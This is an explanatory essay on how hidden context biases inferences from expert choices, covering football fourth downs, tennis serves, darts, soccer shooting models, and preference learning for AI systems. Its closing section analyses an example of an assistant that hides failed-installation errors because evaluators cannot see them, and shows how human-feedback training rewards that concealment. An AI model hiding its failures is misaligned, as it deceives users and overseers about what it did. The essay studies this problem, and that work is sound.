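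Not all fourth-down estimates have adopted the more precise measurements of distance. In 2024, Brill and Wyner estimated success rates from play-by-play records, which still give distances in whole yards. The 2025 study by Brill and colleagues addressed a separate problem, the limited number of games. Lopez's figure of 0.22 wins covers 2017 to 2019. Coaches have become bolder since then, so their remaining caution may lose them fewer games. Press coverage still repeats the simpler conclusion. In October 2026, Smith reported that studies consistently favour going for it more often.

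### The Heckman correction

When the missing variable hasn't been measured, researchers can model how coaches decide which attempts to make and use that model to correct the success rates. The economist James Heckman developed this kind of correction in the 1970s. According to the textbook chapter *Endogenous Sample Selection*, one early application was to women's wages, which researchers could observe only for women who chose to work.

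The first step is to estimate the probability that a coach goes for it from the recorded facts. The usual model is a probit,

P(go for it) = Φ(z)

where z is a weighted sum of those facts and Φ converts it to a probability using the normal distribution.

The second step is to calculate a correction term for each attempt:

m(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at z. The term m measures how strongly the unrecorded reasons favoured going for it, on average, among coaches who did. It is about 1.75 when the probability of going for it, based on the recorded facts, was 10 percent, and about 0.20 when it was 90 percent. A coach who goes for it when few others would probably has a strong reason that the data don't include.

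The third step is to add this term to the model of results. As the guide *Heckman selection model* explains, the average result among the attempts that took place is

E[Y | x, attempt] = b·x + ρσm(z)

where x contains the recorded facts that affect the result and b their weights. The correlation ρ shows whether the unrecorded reasons for going for it also tend to improve the result, and σ is the spread of the unrecorded influences on the result. If ρ is positive, the attempts went better than the same plays would have gone for a typical team. To predict how a typical team would do, the analyst keeps b·x and drops the last term. When the result is simply success or failure, researchers usually estimate a probit for the decision and another for success together, but the reasoning is the same.

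The method works best with an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects the decision but does not directly affect the result. Without one, m(z) depends only on facts already in the model of results, and because it is close to a straight line over much of its range, the data can separate it from the other terms only through its slight curvature. The correction then depends heavily on the assumption that the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution.

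The score late in a game may not satisfy the exclusion restriction. It affects the decision to go for it, since a coach who trails with a minute left must do so whatever his chances. But it may also be related to success, because trailing teams tend to be weaker and defenses may prepare differently for a desperate opponent.

### Adams's early tests

Adams (2006), in *Estimating the Value of “Going For It” (When No One Does)*, applied this method to Romer's seasons, using 11,358 fourth downs, 1,332 of them attempts. He estimated ρ at −0.04 (standard error 0.06), so he found almost no sign of selection. The corrected success rates were within about two percentage points of the third-down rates Romer had used.

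This supports Romer less than it appears to. Adams assumed that success depended only on the yards to go, and that score, time, field position and the identity of the teams affected only the decision. But good teams surely succeed more often. He warned that the correction relied on assumptions about distributions and functional forms. He also pointed out that the data did not separate fourth-and-inches from fourth-and-1, a difference he thought was very important. Lopez measured that difference more than a decade later.

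Adams also tried to avoid selection by running 535 fourth-down attempts in the video game Madden NFL 07, varying the teams and situations and choosing between passes and runs himself. In his preferred version, success rates were up to 8 percentage points below the third-down rates, but the difference was not statistically significant. Coaches' judgement no longer determined which teams made which attempts, but the results came from a commercial program whose workings Adams could not inspect.

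The results of his third method supported the coaches' choices. He modelled each play as a game in which the offense chooses a pass or a run and the defense prepares for one of them. A long gain is relatively less valuable on fourth down than on third, because keeping the ball matters more, so both sides change their strategies. Adams estimated the model from third-down plays and calculated the fourth-down equilibrium. The resulting success rates in a team's own half were so low that kicking there was usually right.

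Those rates are hard to believe. For the team Adams used as his example, the 95 percent interval for the chance of converting fourth-and-1 at its own 25-yard line was 21 to 31 percent. At the 15-yard line, the model gave slightly negative probabilities, which he treated as zero. Lopez later put the success rate for even the longest fourth-and-1 attempts at 55 percent. Those attempts came from all over the field, but it is hard to see why gaining a yard should be nearly impossible near a team's own goal line. Adams's broader objection is still reasonable, because defenses may play differently on fourth down and third-down rates may not carry over exactly.

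### Why the bias changes direction

Daly-Grafstein applied a more general version of the Heckman model to the 2014 to 2021 seasons and found that the success rates of actual attempts overstated the chance of converting on fourth-and-short and understated it on fourth-and-long.

The correlation ρ changes sign because coaches go for it under different conditions on fourth-and-short and fourth-and-8. On fourth-and-short, a coach often has a real choice, and he is more likely to go for it if his offense is strong or needs less than a full yard. The attempts therefore come from teams with better chances than the data suggest, and ρ is positive. On fourth-and-8, few coaches go for it unless they are losing and running out of time. Weaker teams are in that position more often, so the attempts come from teams with worse chances than the data suggest, and ρ is negative.

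Adams's estimate of almost zero might therefore combine two opposite biases. He fitted a single correlation to attempts from every quarter and distance, so the positive correlation among coaches who had a choice could have cancelled the negative one among those who did not.

Brill and Wyner give a rough idea of the size of the second bias. Teams that went for it on fourth-and-5 were 1.7-point underdogs on average and succeeded 42.7 percent of the time, while the estimate for two evenly matched teams was 43.7 percent. Adjusting for the betting odds corrects only for the weakness that bookmakers can see, so the full bias may be larger than one percentage point.

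Raw success rates make kicks on fourth-and-short look worse than they were and kicks on fourth-and-long look better. An analyst who corrects only the first of these biases could judge coaches too generously.

### From hidden distance to apparent fear

A missing variable that makes coaches look mistaken can also make them look afraid of failure. Suppose a coach wants to gain points but also dislikes failure, and he faces ten plays recorded in the event log as fourth-and-1. On four of them he has inches to go and a 0.79 chance of success, so he goes for it. On the other six he has almost two yards to go and a 0.55 chance, so he kicks.

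As in the earlier punting example, success is worth +1.5 points, failure −2.0 and a punt −0.5. The table shows what three analysts would infer about the coach's quantile τ and private cost of failure from his usual choice in each situation they can distinguish.

| What the analyst uses | Chance of success assigned to the plays | Inferred τ | Inferred cost of failure, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
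| Success rate of the coach's attempts | 0.79 for all ten | At most 0.21 | At least 6.0 |
| Average chance over all ten plays | 0.65 for all ten | At most 0.35 | At least 2.1 |
| Exact distance | 0.79 for four, 0.55 for six | 0.21 to 0.45 | 0.9 to 6.0 |

If the coach's real τ is 0.40, only the third analyst's range includes it. The first analyst sees the coach usually kick when the chance of success appears to be 79 percent, and concludes that he dreads failure almost as much as he would value a touchdown.

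The second analyst has removed the selection bias, as Romer tried to do by using third-down plays, but still overstates the coach's caution. The correct average for the ten plays doesn't match any single play, and the coach responds to each play individually. A Heckman correction has the same limitation if it only recovers the right average.

Lopez's 40 percent reduction applies to the wins lost through caution, not to τ, so it does not show how much this problem inflates the gap Sandholtz and colleagues found between coaches and the 4th Down Bot. Refitting τ with exact distances would measure the inflation directly on fourth-and-1, but it would change little on fourth-and-2, where the hidden difference was small.

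The problem also affects comparisons between coaches. Daly-Grafstein's model has a separate term for each coach's tendency to go for it after accounting for the situation and the team's ability. A coach with an unusually reliable short-yardage play would get a high value even if he had no special liking for risk, unless the measure of ability captured that play.

### How strong would another hidden variable have to be?

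Besides the exact distance, coaches had information that even tracking data omit. Lopez's examples include the play the coach originally called and how the defense would have lined up against a different formation. The measured distances are also imperfect. The league considers its tracking accurate to within 12 inches, or a third of a yard, which is slightly more than the typical difference in distance between attempts and kicks on fourth-and-1. Random errors of this kind would leave part of the bias uncorrected, so the true gain could be below 2.2 percentage points.

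Sensitivity analysis is a way to deal with unmeasured variables. The tutorial *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* suggests it when the groups in a comparison may still differ after adjustment. The analyst asks how strong a hidden variable would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether one that strong is likely to exist.

In a simple version, the hidden variable is either present or absent, and

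bias = difference in how common it is × its effect on the gain

Suppose an injured blocker lowers the gain from going for it by 5 percentage points of win probability. Such injuries could account for the whole remaining gain of 2.2 points only if they were 44 percentage points more common among kicks than among attempts (0.44 × 5 = 2.2). They would have to affect, for example, half of all kicks and only 6 percent of attempts, which is hard to believe.

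Lopez's results provide a more realistic scale because they show how much one real hidden variable mattered. Using exact distance lowered the estimated gain by 1.6 points, to 2.2. If biases add up, another hidden variable would need about 1.4 times the effect of exact distance to remove the remaining gain. It would need only about 0.4 times that effect to lower the bottom of the interval from 0.6 to zero, and the data would then no longer clearly show that coaches were too cautious.

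The second possibility is plausible. Any single injury or formation probably matters less than the distance to the first down, but a coach considers several such factors at once, and they can all count against an attempt on the same play.

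## Experiments and simulations in which the right answer is known

Lopez could measure the hidden distance on fourth down because the league had put chips in the players' pads. But no sensor records where a player was trying to send the ball, or what would have happened if he had chosen differently. Researchers can sometimes fill these gaps by asking players to name a target before they act, or by simulating decisions whose true effects they set themselves.

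### Marked targets for tennis serves

The minimax tests in tennis covered only the server's choice of side. He also has to decide how close to the line to aim. A ball near the line is harder to return, but a server with a large execution error will often miss the service box if he aims there. Match records show only where the ball landed, so a serve that bounces a metre inside the line could have been aimed there, or aimed closer to the line and hit inaccurately.

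In a 2026 experiment, Sandholtz and colleagues asked eight members of Brigham Young University's men's tennis team to point out the best places to aim their serves. Each player chose four targets, one near the sideline and one near the centre line in each of the two service boxes, and an assistant marked them with tape. All said they would use the same targets for first and second serves. They then served toward randomly assigned targets, against a returner who did not know which target came next. The players did not play out the points. An assistant misted each ball with water so that it left a mark where it bounced, and the researchers measured the positions of the marks. They recorded 401 first serves and 166 second serves.

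The researchers modelled the landing positions separately for each combination of player, target and first or second serve, which makes 64 combinations:

Z ~ N(m, Σ)

Z is where a serve lands, and N is a two-dimensional normal distribution. Its centre, m, does not have to lie on the tape. Σ describes how widely the serves scatter in each direction.

The 111 serves that hit the net have no landing position. Leaving them out would make the players' serves look deeper than they were, because the net mostly stops balls that would have landed short. The model treats each one as a serve that would have landed closer to the net than some threshold, and estimates that threshold along with its other parameters. Each combination had only about nine serves, so the estimate of its scatter also draws on the same player's other serves.

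### Working out the best target

To find the best targets, Sandholtz and colleagues modelled a point as a Markov decision process with two states, first serve and second serve. The server chooses where to aim and receives a reward of 1 for winning the point and −1 for losing it.

An example with invented numbers shows why a player should choose different targets for his first and second serves. If he aims safely, 90 percent of his serves land in and he wins 52 percent of those points. If he aims boldly, 70 percent land in and he wins 62 percent of those. On the second serve, the safe target wins 0.9 × 0.52 = 46.8 percent of points and the bold one wins 43.4 percent, so he should aim safely. On the first serve, he still has a 46.8 percent chance of winning the point after a miss, so the bold target wins 0.434 + 0.3 × 0.468 = 57.4 percent of points, compared with 51.5 percent for the safe one.

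The real calculation covers every possible target and uses each player's scatter. The best second-serve target was about twice as far inside the line as the best first-serve target. For serves from the right-hand side toward the centre line, the average distance was 1.26 metres for second serves and 0.60 metres for first serves. For three players, a few percent of the simulated solutions put the best first-serve target slightly outside the box, because a second serve can be worth more than a badly placed first serve.

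### What players said and what they did

The players' stated targets were closer to the line, and so more aggressive, than the centres of their serves in 57 of the 64 combinations (56 by the count in the paper's detailed results). In those combinations, the gap averaged 0.37 metres on first serves and 0.56 metres on second serves, although the players had said that their targets would be the same for both.

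The stated targets were also more aggressive than the computed optimum in 61 of the 64 combinations. The centres of the serves were more aggressive than the optimum in 44, but much closer to it than the targets were. Their difference from the optimum was statistically clear in only 17 of the 64.

These players seem to take too much risk if judged only by their interviews, but about the right amount if judged only by their serves. Sandholtz and colleagues suggest that the players may have named ambitious targets to impress the assistant coach and teammates who were present. Experienced players may also have learned where to serve without being able to put it into words.

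The players may also have aimed at the tape, as the researchers had asked, and consistently missed on the same side. The distance between the tape and the centre of a player's serves would then be an error that happened to help him, rather than a deliberate choice of a better target. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the tape shows only where a player said he would aim, which may differ from where he was aiming as he swung.

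The evidence that the players served nearly optimally is weaker than the evidence that their serves departed from their stated targets. Each combination had about five second serves on average, and two had only one, so the analysis could easily miss a real difference from the optimum. The model's starting assumption is also that the serves centre near the tape, which pulls the estimated centres toward the stated targets. The true gap between the stated targets and the serves is therefore probably larger than reported, and the serves may have been even closer to the optimum.

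The optimum depends on a model of how often a serve to each spot wins the point. The model comes from professional play at the Australian Open, adjusted for each college player's serve speed. College opponents may return serves differently, which would change the optimum. The gap between stated targets and actual serves does not depend on this model, but it might differ in a real match, where points count and no coach has just asked the player for a target.

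### Aim, skill or judgement

Most sports have no marked targets, so researchers must infer where players were aiming. In *Separating Intent from Execution*, Ludwig, Brill and Wyner (2025) estimate the intended location of each baseball pitch from the pitcher's own habits and the game situation. They measure his control by how far the pitch missed that location. If a pitcher always misses on the same side, this approach could place his target where his pitches usually go and so overstate his control.

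A poor result can also come from a poor choice of target. *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) estimates a player's scatter, σ, together with the quality of his choices, β. It assumes that he is Boltzmann-rational, so the higher β is, the more reliably he chooses targets with a high value. A target's value is the average score he would get by aiming there, given his scatter. The ball or dart then misses the target by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The method considers many pairs of σ and β, and after each throw it raises the probability of the pairs that made the throw more likely.

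Suppose a dart player has a good target at 0 on a line and a poor one at 10. He might always aim at the good target with a scatter of 8, or pick between the two at random with a scatter of 2. A dart at 10 is 4.4 times as likely if he picks at random, while a dart at 5 is 4.7 times as likely if he always aims at the good target. Over many throws, tight clusters around poor targets suggest bad judgement, and a wide spread around good ones suggests bad execution. An analyst who assumed perfect judgement would attribute every dart at 10 to bad execution.

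Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested the method on simulated dart players whose scatter and judgement they had set. They shuffled the numbers on the board before each throw so that the best target kept moving. For players who chose by the Boltzmann rule, the method's estimate of scatter after 1,000 throws had a typical error of about 6 millimetres. A method that assumed perfect choices and used only the scores had a typical error of 26 millimetres.

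Judgement was much harder to estimate. Once a player's scatter exceeded about 100 millimetres, on a board with a radius of 170, the estimates were very inaccurate. A wide scatter hides where the player aimed and makes many targets almost equally good, so his choices have little effect on his score.

One kind of simulated player deliberately aimed far from the best target, giving up a set share of the points to hide his accuracy. The method estimated his scatter less accurately, with a typical error of 15 millimetres. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera point out that he was in effect pursuing a second reward that the method did not account for. An analyst would see a low β and might call it bad judgement, just as they might mistake a coach's fear of blame for a misjudgement of the odds.

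They also applied the method to real fastballs by 20 major-league pitchers, the ten who allowed the fewest walks per inning in 2021 and the ten who allowed the most. A walk usually means the pitcher could not hit the strike zone. The method rated all ten low-walk pitchers as more accurate than all ten high-walk pitchers. This is encouraging, but choosing the two extremes made the test easy. The method also ranked six high-walk pitchers among the ten best decision makers. These six may choose their targets well, but no independent measure of pitchers' judgement exists to confirm it. The darts results suggest that scatter makes such estimates unreliable.

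The method assumes that players know their own scatter and that their misses average out to zero. The serve experiment casts doubt on both assumptions, since the players' stated targets would have suited more accurate servers and their serves did not centre on the tape. A server who overrates his accuracy and one who enjoys hitting aces will both aim too close to the line, and the method would give both a low β. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) relaxes a different assumption, that a player's skill stays constant.

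### Should he shoot?

A record of where players aimed would still not show what would have happened if they had chosen another action. Verronneau, Ortiz-Angel and Perchet (2026), in *Should They Shoot?*, study this problem for a soccer player near the goal who can shoot or keep the ball. They want the average causal effect of shooting in situation x,

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

where Y(1) is 1 if the team would soon score after a shot and 0 if it would not, and Y(0) is the same for keeping the ball. A rule that knew τ would recommend shooting whenever it was positive. Players rarely shoot in many situations, so there are few shots to learn from, and those few may be unusual.

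In an invented example, 100 situations look identical in the data, but in ten of them the player can see a gap in the defense.

| | Situations | Shots taken | Chance of a goal from a shot | Chance of a goal if he keeps the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| No gap | 90 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The ten shots score 24.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 5 percent for keeping the ball, so shooting appears to raise the chance of a goal by 19.4 percentage points. If players shot in all 100 situations, they would score 4.8 percent of the time. An analyst who compares recorded shots with recorded non-shots will therefore recommend shooting, even though its average effect across all 100 situations is slightly negative.

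Verronneau and colleagues built a simulation with the same structure, in which a hidden factor makes players more likely to shoot and their shots more likely to score. They trained DragonNet, a neural network for estimating causal effects, on the data an analyst could see. It recommended shooting in 99 percent of situations. Its regret, the average loss compared with the best rule that uses only the recorded facts, was 0.46 percentage points of scoring probability.

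The paper reports that where players shot less than 10 percent of the time, the hidden factor added a bias of about 1.94 to the estimated effect, while the true effect was about −0.01. These numbers can't both be differences in probability, because the estimated effect would then be about 1.93, and a difference in probability can't exceed 1. The paper doesn't state the scale, so readers can't tell how many percentage points the standard estimate was off by. The bias might be in log-odds, the units in which the simulation defines the hidden factor's influence.

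### Players' choices as a hint

To correct the bias, Verronneau and colleagues assume that professionals tend to shoot where shooting helps. They add a penalty to DragonNet's training whenever its estimated effect, τ̂, disagrees with what the player did:

penalty = log(1 + exp(−c S τ̂))

S is 1 if the player shot and −1 if he did not, and c sets how sharply the penalty responds. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the network's other objectives, such as predicting goals accurately.

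If players shoot with probability e in some situation, the penalty on its own is smallest when

τ̂ = (1/c) log(e/(1 − e))

This is negative whenever players shoot less than half the time. In the example with the hidden gap, players shoot 10 percent of the time, so with c = 10, the value the researchers used for real matches, the penalty pulls the estimate from +0.194 toward −0.22. With a suitable weight, the estimate becomes negative, which is the correct sign.

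In the simulation, the best weights cut regret from 0.46 to 0.13 percentage points, and the model recommended shooting in about 30 percent of situations. The researchers could identify the best weights because they knew the true effects, which nobody knows for a real match.

The penalty also corrected only some of the errors in situations where players shot less than 10 percent of the time. DragonNet got the sign of the effect wrong in 87 percent of these situations without the penalty and in 63 percent with it. Shooting was the better choice in only 5 percent of them, so a rule of never shooting would have been wrong far less often than either model.

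Low regret also doesn't mean the model would choose better than the players. In the example, the best rule that uses only recorded facts is never to shoot, which yields 5 goals per 100 situations. The players score 6.9, because they usually shoot when they see the gap. A coach who replaced their judgement with that rule would lose almost two goals per 100 situations, even though the rule has no regret. For a similar problem in medicine, *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) proposes leaving early treatment decisions to physicians, who know things the records lack, and switching to a computed rule once the records contain enough of what they know.

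### The test on real matches

Verronneau and colleagues then trained the models on event and tracking data from six leagues and tested them on 22,507 later decisions near the goal, of which 31.4 percent were shots. The table gives percentages of all decisions, with a rule of never shooting added for comparison.

| Model | Recommends shooting | Agrees with the player | Would shoot where he did not | Would not shoot where he did |
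|---|---|---|---|---|
| DragonNet | 81.8 | 28.9 | 60.7 | 10.4 |
| Penalty without DragonNet's other corrections | 44.4 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 9.7 |
| DragonNet with the penalty | 39.4 | 70.3 | 18.9 | 10.8 |
| Never shoot | 0 | 68.6 | 0 | 31.4 |

The combined model agrees with 70.3 percent of the players' decisions, only 1.7 percentage points more than a rule of never shooting would. It is more informative than that margin suggests, because it agrees with about two-thirds of the players' shots and 72 percent of their decisions not to shoot. DragonNet alone agrees with about the same share of the shots but only 12 percent of the decisions not to shoot, so nearly all the improvement over DragonNet comes from making the model shoot less often.

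The two models predicted goals about equally well. Given one decision that led to a goal and one that did not, each model assigned a higher chance of a goal to the one that did about 80 percent of the time. Forecasting accuracy therefore can't show whether a team should follow a model that shoots 82 percent of the time or one that shoots 39 percent.

Standard methods for estimating how a new rule would perform favoured more shooting. One of them estimated a scoring rate of 8.4 percent for always shooting, 7.6 percent for the combined model and 5.1 percent for never shooting. Verronneau and colleagues argue that these estimates have the same hidden bias as DragonNet, because they rely on the few, unusually promising shots that players took in unlikely situations. That is plausible, but without these estimates, the main evidence for the combined model's recommendations is that they resemble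 what players do, and the researchers trained the model to produce that resemblance.

The same problem affects a correlation of 0.70 between how often players shoot in a situation and the model's estimated benefit of shooting. The researchers take this correlation as support for their assumption that players' choices carry useful information. But the penalty pushes the estimated benefit toward a function of how often players shoot, so a strong correlation would appear even if the players' choices were badly mistaken.

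### When the hint misleads

Suppose that no gap is hidden and the players are too timid. Shooting would lead to a goal 10 percent of the time and keeping the ball 5 percent, but the players shoot only 10 percent of the time. A standard model would correctly estimate that shooting has a benefit of 5 percentage points. The penalty would still pull the estimate toward −0.22, because the players shoot as rarely as in the example with the hidden gap. Verronneau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can use match records alone to test their assumption about players.

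There is some evidence that football teams are timid. Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues (2021), in *Leaving Goals on the Pitch*, modelled 17 Premier League teams over two seasons and concluded that they probably took too few long-distance shots. Shooting 10 to 20 percent more often from certain areas would probably have gained a team 0.5 to 1.5 goals a season.

Hidden context may also distort that conclusion. The model describes each situation only by the ball's location, so it can't distinguish a player with a clear view of goal from one with three defenders in front of him. Van Roy and colleagues allow for extra shots being of lower quality. But they also report that seven frequent long-distance shooters scored from 6.5 percent of their attempts, while their teams scored in only 2.1 percent of the possessions where these players had the ball in the same zone and did not shoot. Players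 probably shoot when they have room, so this comparison resembles the misleading one in the hidden-gap example.

The hint can mislead even if every player chooses perfectly. Suppose players see a gap in 40 percent of the situations that look alike in the data, and shoot only then. Shooting raises the chance of a goal from 5 to 30 percent when there is a gap and lowers it from 5 to 2 percent when there isn't. The average effect of shooting is 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 3 = +8.2 percentage points, but the penalty pulls the estimate below zero because players shoot less than half the time. We can infer from their choices how often shooting is better but not by how much, and the sign of the average depends on both.

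Hüyük, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Expertise*, distinguish being an expert from making the best choice. In their definition, a decision maker has expertise to the extent that differences in the likely outcomes explain differences in his choices. In one of their examples, a well-informed but cautious doctor treats only patients who would benefit greatly. The doctor's choices reveal a lot about who benefits, but patients gain only half as much as they would if the doctor treated everyone who stood to benefit. A player who shoots only when he is almost sure to score would be a similar expert. Analysts could learn from his choices which situations are better for shooting, but they would be wrong to assume that shooting hurts wherever he declines.

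Hüyük and colleagues also prove that greater expertise reduces overlap. If players always shot when they saw a gap and never otherwise, the data would contain no shots taken without a gap. With less overlap, analysts would have to rely more on the players' judgement and would have less data to check it against.

### Finding out what the player saw

Researchers can test whether experts use information that the records lack. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) checks whether an expert's prediction helps forecast the outcome after accounting for the recorded facts, and applies the test to emergency physicians deciding whom to admit to hospital. A positive result shows that the expert has information beyond the records, but not that this information leads to better decisions.

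Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that extra knowledge improves a decision only if it changes which action is best. Suppose a model gives a shot a 2 percent chance of scoring, and the player can see that the chance is really 4 percent. He knows more than the model, but he should still keep the ball if keeping it is worth 5 percent. Shah and colleagues tested this with radiologists, whose readings of chest X-rays improved a computer model's predictions. When the rewards justified acting on a condition only if its probability exceeded five in six, the readings left the best action unchanged in 97 percent of the cases where the radiologists disagreed most with the model.

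Researchers can find out what the extra information is by asking people about their decisions as well as observing them. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) propose showing a doctor two patients who look alike in the records and asking why only one was treated. Lopez found that matching fourth-down plays on recorded facts made the hidden difference in distance larger. Plečko and colleagues use this effect deliberately, since a hidden reason is easier to name when nothing else distinguishes the two cases. Their theory assumes that each hidden factor makes treatment more likely and that such factors tend to occur together. So far they have tested the idea on partly simulated hospital data, using doctors' written notes as a substitute for what the doctors knew.

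A soccer analyst could do the same with two video clips, one of a player who shot and one of a player who did not. The serve experiment is a reason not to accept the answers without checking them. If players mention a gap in the defense, the analyst can measure such gaps in the tracking data and see whether they predict both shots and goals.

Overruling players at random would give stronger evidence. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) describes an earlier method by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues for recording what a person is inclined to do and comparing the results of each action among people with the same inclination. In a training match, a player could signal that he intends to keep the ball, and a coach could sometimes tell him to shoot anyway. In the example with the hidden gap, those forced shots would score only 2.6 percent of the time, less than the 5 percent from keeping the ball,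 so the players were right to decline. If the players were just timid, the forced shots would score 10 percent of the time. Doctors often can't overrule a patient's choice, for ethical or practical reasons, but a soccer coach can easily overrule a player's. However, defenders might notice the signal, and players may shoot differently when following an order.

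## The same problems in AI systems that learn from people

Verronneau and colleagues assumed that professional players tend to shoot when shooting helps. Many AI systems similarly depend on people's choices being roughly right given what they know. Researchers have studied what happens when people choose badly or act on information the system lacks, and many of the resulting errors in inference resemble those in sport. But an AI system also acts on what it infers and can sometimes ask people what they want.

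### The evidence developers use

Developers use several kinds of evidence to teach a language model, a program that writes text, what people want. Written specifications state how the model should behave. Demonstrations are examples for it to copy, such as answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), developers typically fit a reward model to the pooled comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

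The usual reward model relies on a formula for noisy choice, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the user's request (the prompt), y and y′ are two answers, r is the reward, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. An answer with a reward one point higher than the other's should win 73 percent of comparisons.

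Recommender systems, which choose the news or videos a person sees, learn from usage data. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as ratings, from implicit feedback, such as viewing, saving and forwarding. Implicit feedback is the closest to play data, because people act for their own purposes and the log doesn't record their reasons. Demonstrations also record actions, but the person acting is often trying to teach. Comparisons differ more from play data because the developer can choose the question. A written specification doesn't require anyone to infer aims from behaviour.

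In practice, comparisons can resemble usage data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that developers often collect them from users who type their own question and pick one of two replies. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train models on this feedback.

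### How much context would make the experts look right?

Lopez could measure how much the missing distance had distorted estimates for fourth-and-1, but in most fields nobody can measure afterward what the experts saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much missing information it would take to make the experts' choices look nearly optimal.

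In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose badly a quarter of the time. But the records are equally consistent with doctors who always choose correctly, using a measurement the analyst lacks.

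The method gives each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, its own adjustment to the reward:

rₙ(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σₖ κₖ(x) zₙₖ(a)

Here x is the recorded situation, a is the action, and r is a reward function that all episodes share. The researchers place reference points among the recorded situations. The weight κₖ(x) is 1 at the k-th point and falls toward zero farther away, and zₙₖ(a) is the extra reward for action a near that point in episode n. The total size of the z values measures how much missing context the episode needs. This form also prevents the algorithm from making z arbitrarily small and offsetting that with a huge multiplying constant.

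The first phase sets every z to zero and runs ordinary IRL, which finds the best explanation based only on the recorded facts. The second phase freezes the shared reward and lets z vary. One penalty limits the size of z, and another keeps the Q-values for z = 0 close to those from the first phase, so any improvement has to come from z. In the blood-pressure example, the first phase would learn a reward that usually favors B, and the second would add just enough reward to A for the patients who received it.

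Benac and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, a simulator of monthly chemotherapy decisions, and real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, the expert saw a hidden signal about which way to turn, but the algorithm received only the expert's position. In the two medical tests, the researchers hid some of the recorded variables from the algorithm. The table shows the percentage of expert actions that each phase matched. The navigation percentages include only the places where the hidden signal mattered.

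| Test | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions, one signal | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions, two signals | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak variable hidden | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two tissue measures visible | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer, only time visible | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
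| Intensive care, all recorded variables visible | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors visible | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, only time visible | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The higher accuracy is weak evidence for the method, because the algorithm fits each episode's adjustments to the same actions they have to explain. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough z could encode every action. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. The adjustments grew when the researchers hid useful variables and barely changed when the hidden variables carried little information about the doctors' decisions. In the navigation tasks, z was more than twice as large with two independent signals as with one.

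Even with all the recorded variables, the method needed substantial adjustments to account for the intensive-care decisions. The doctors may have used bedside observations that the records omit, but they may also have disagreed with one another or made mistakes. The method can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that the experts chose nearly optimally.

For fourth-and-1 decisions, the method would probably need smaller adjustments once the data included the exact distance. But it would also treat differences between bold and timid coaches as missing context. If every coach were equally afraid of failure, the first phase would build that fear into the shared reward, and the adjustments would stay small. The method therefore detects unexplained variation between episodes and can miss a bias that all the experts share.

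### Causes that the expert can't see either

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden factors that the expert knows about from those that nobody sees at the time. In its airline example, the staff who set profit margins know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. Ticket prices also depend on operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margins.

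Suppose that rising costs push up prices two days in a row. A program trained to imitate the records may treat yesterday's high price as the reason experts charge more today. To avoid this, Shao and colleagues use records old enough that the costs at that time are unrelated to today's. These older records serve as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current disturbance (here, today's costs). Going further back makes a link to today's costs less likely, but it also makes the records less useful for predicting the current situation.

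The method did better than earlier ones in simulations, but it assumes that the disturbances fade with time and add to the expert's intended action. It also can't recover what the expert knew about seasons and events, except for what the program can infer from the history.

Another approach uses proxies, which are recorded variables related to the hidden one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses them to correct estimates of the reward from each action. This requires proxies that carry enough information about the hidden context. It also requires records of the rewards, which an analyst trying to discover someone's aims does not have.

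### Evaluators who see too little

An AI system may know more than the people evaluating it, just as a decision maker in sport usually knows more than the analyst. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A user who sees no error doesn't know whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation.

Suppose leaving the computer alone is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5. If the user believes that nine in ten logs without errors come from untouched computers, they will value such a log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 on average. A failed installation then scores −5 if the error is visible and −0.5 if the assistant hides it, so training on these judgements rewards the assistant for hiding errors. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would only measure the user's mistaken belief more precisely.

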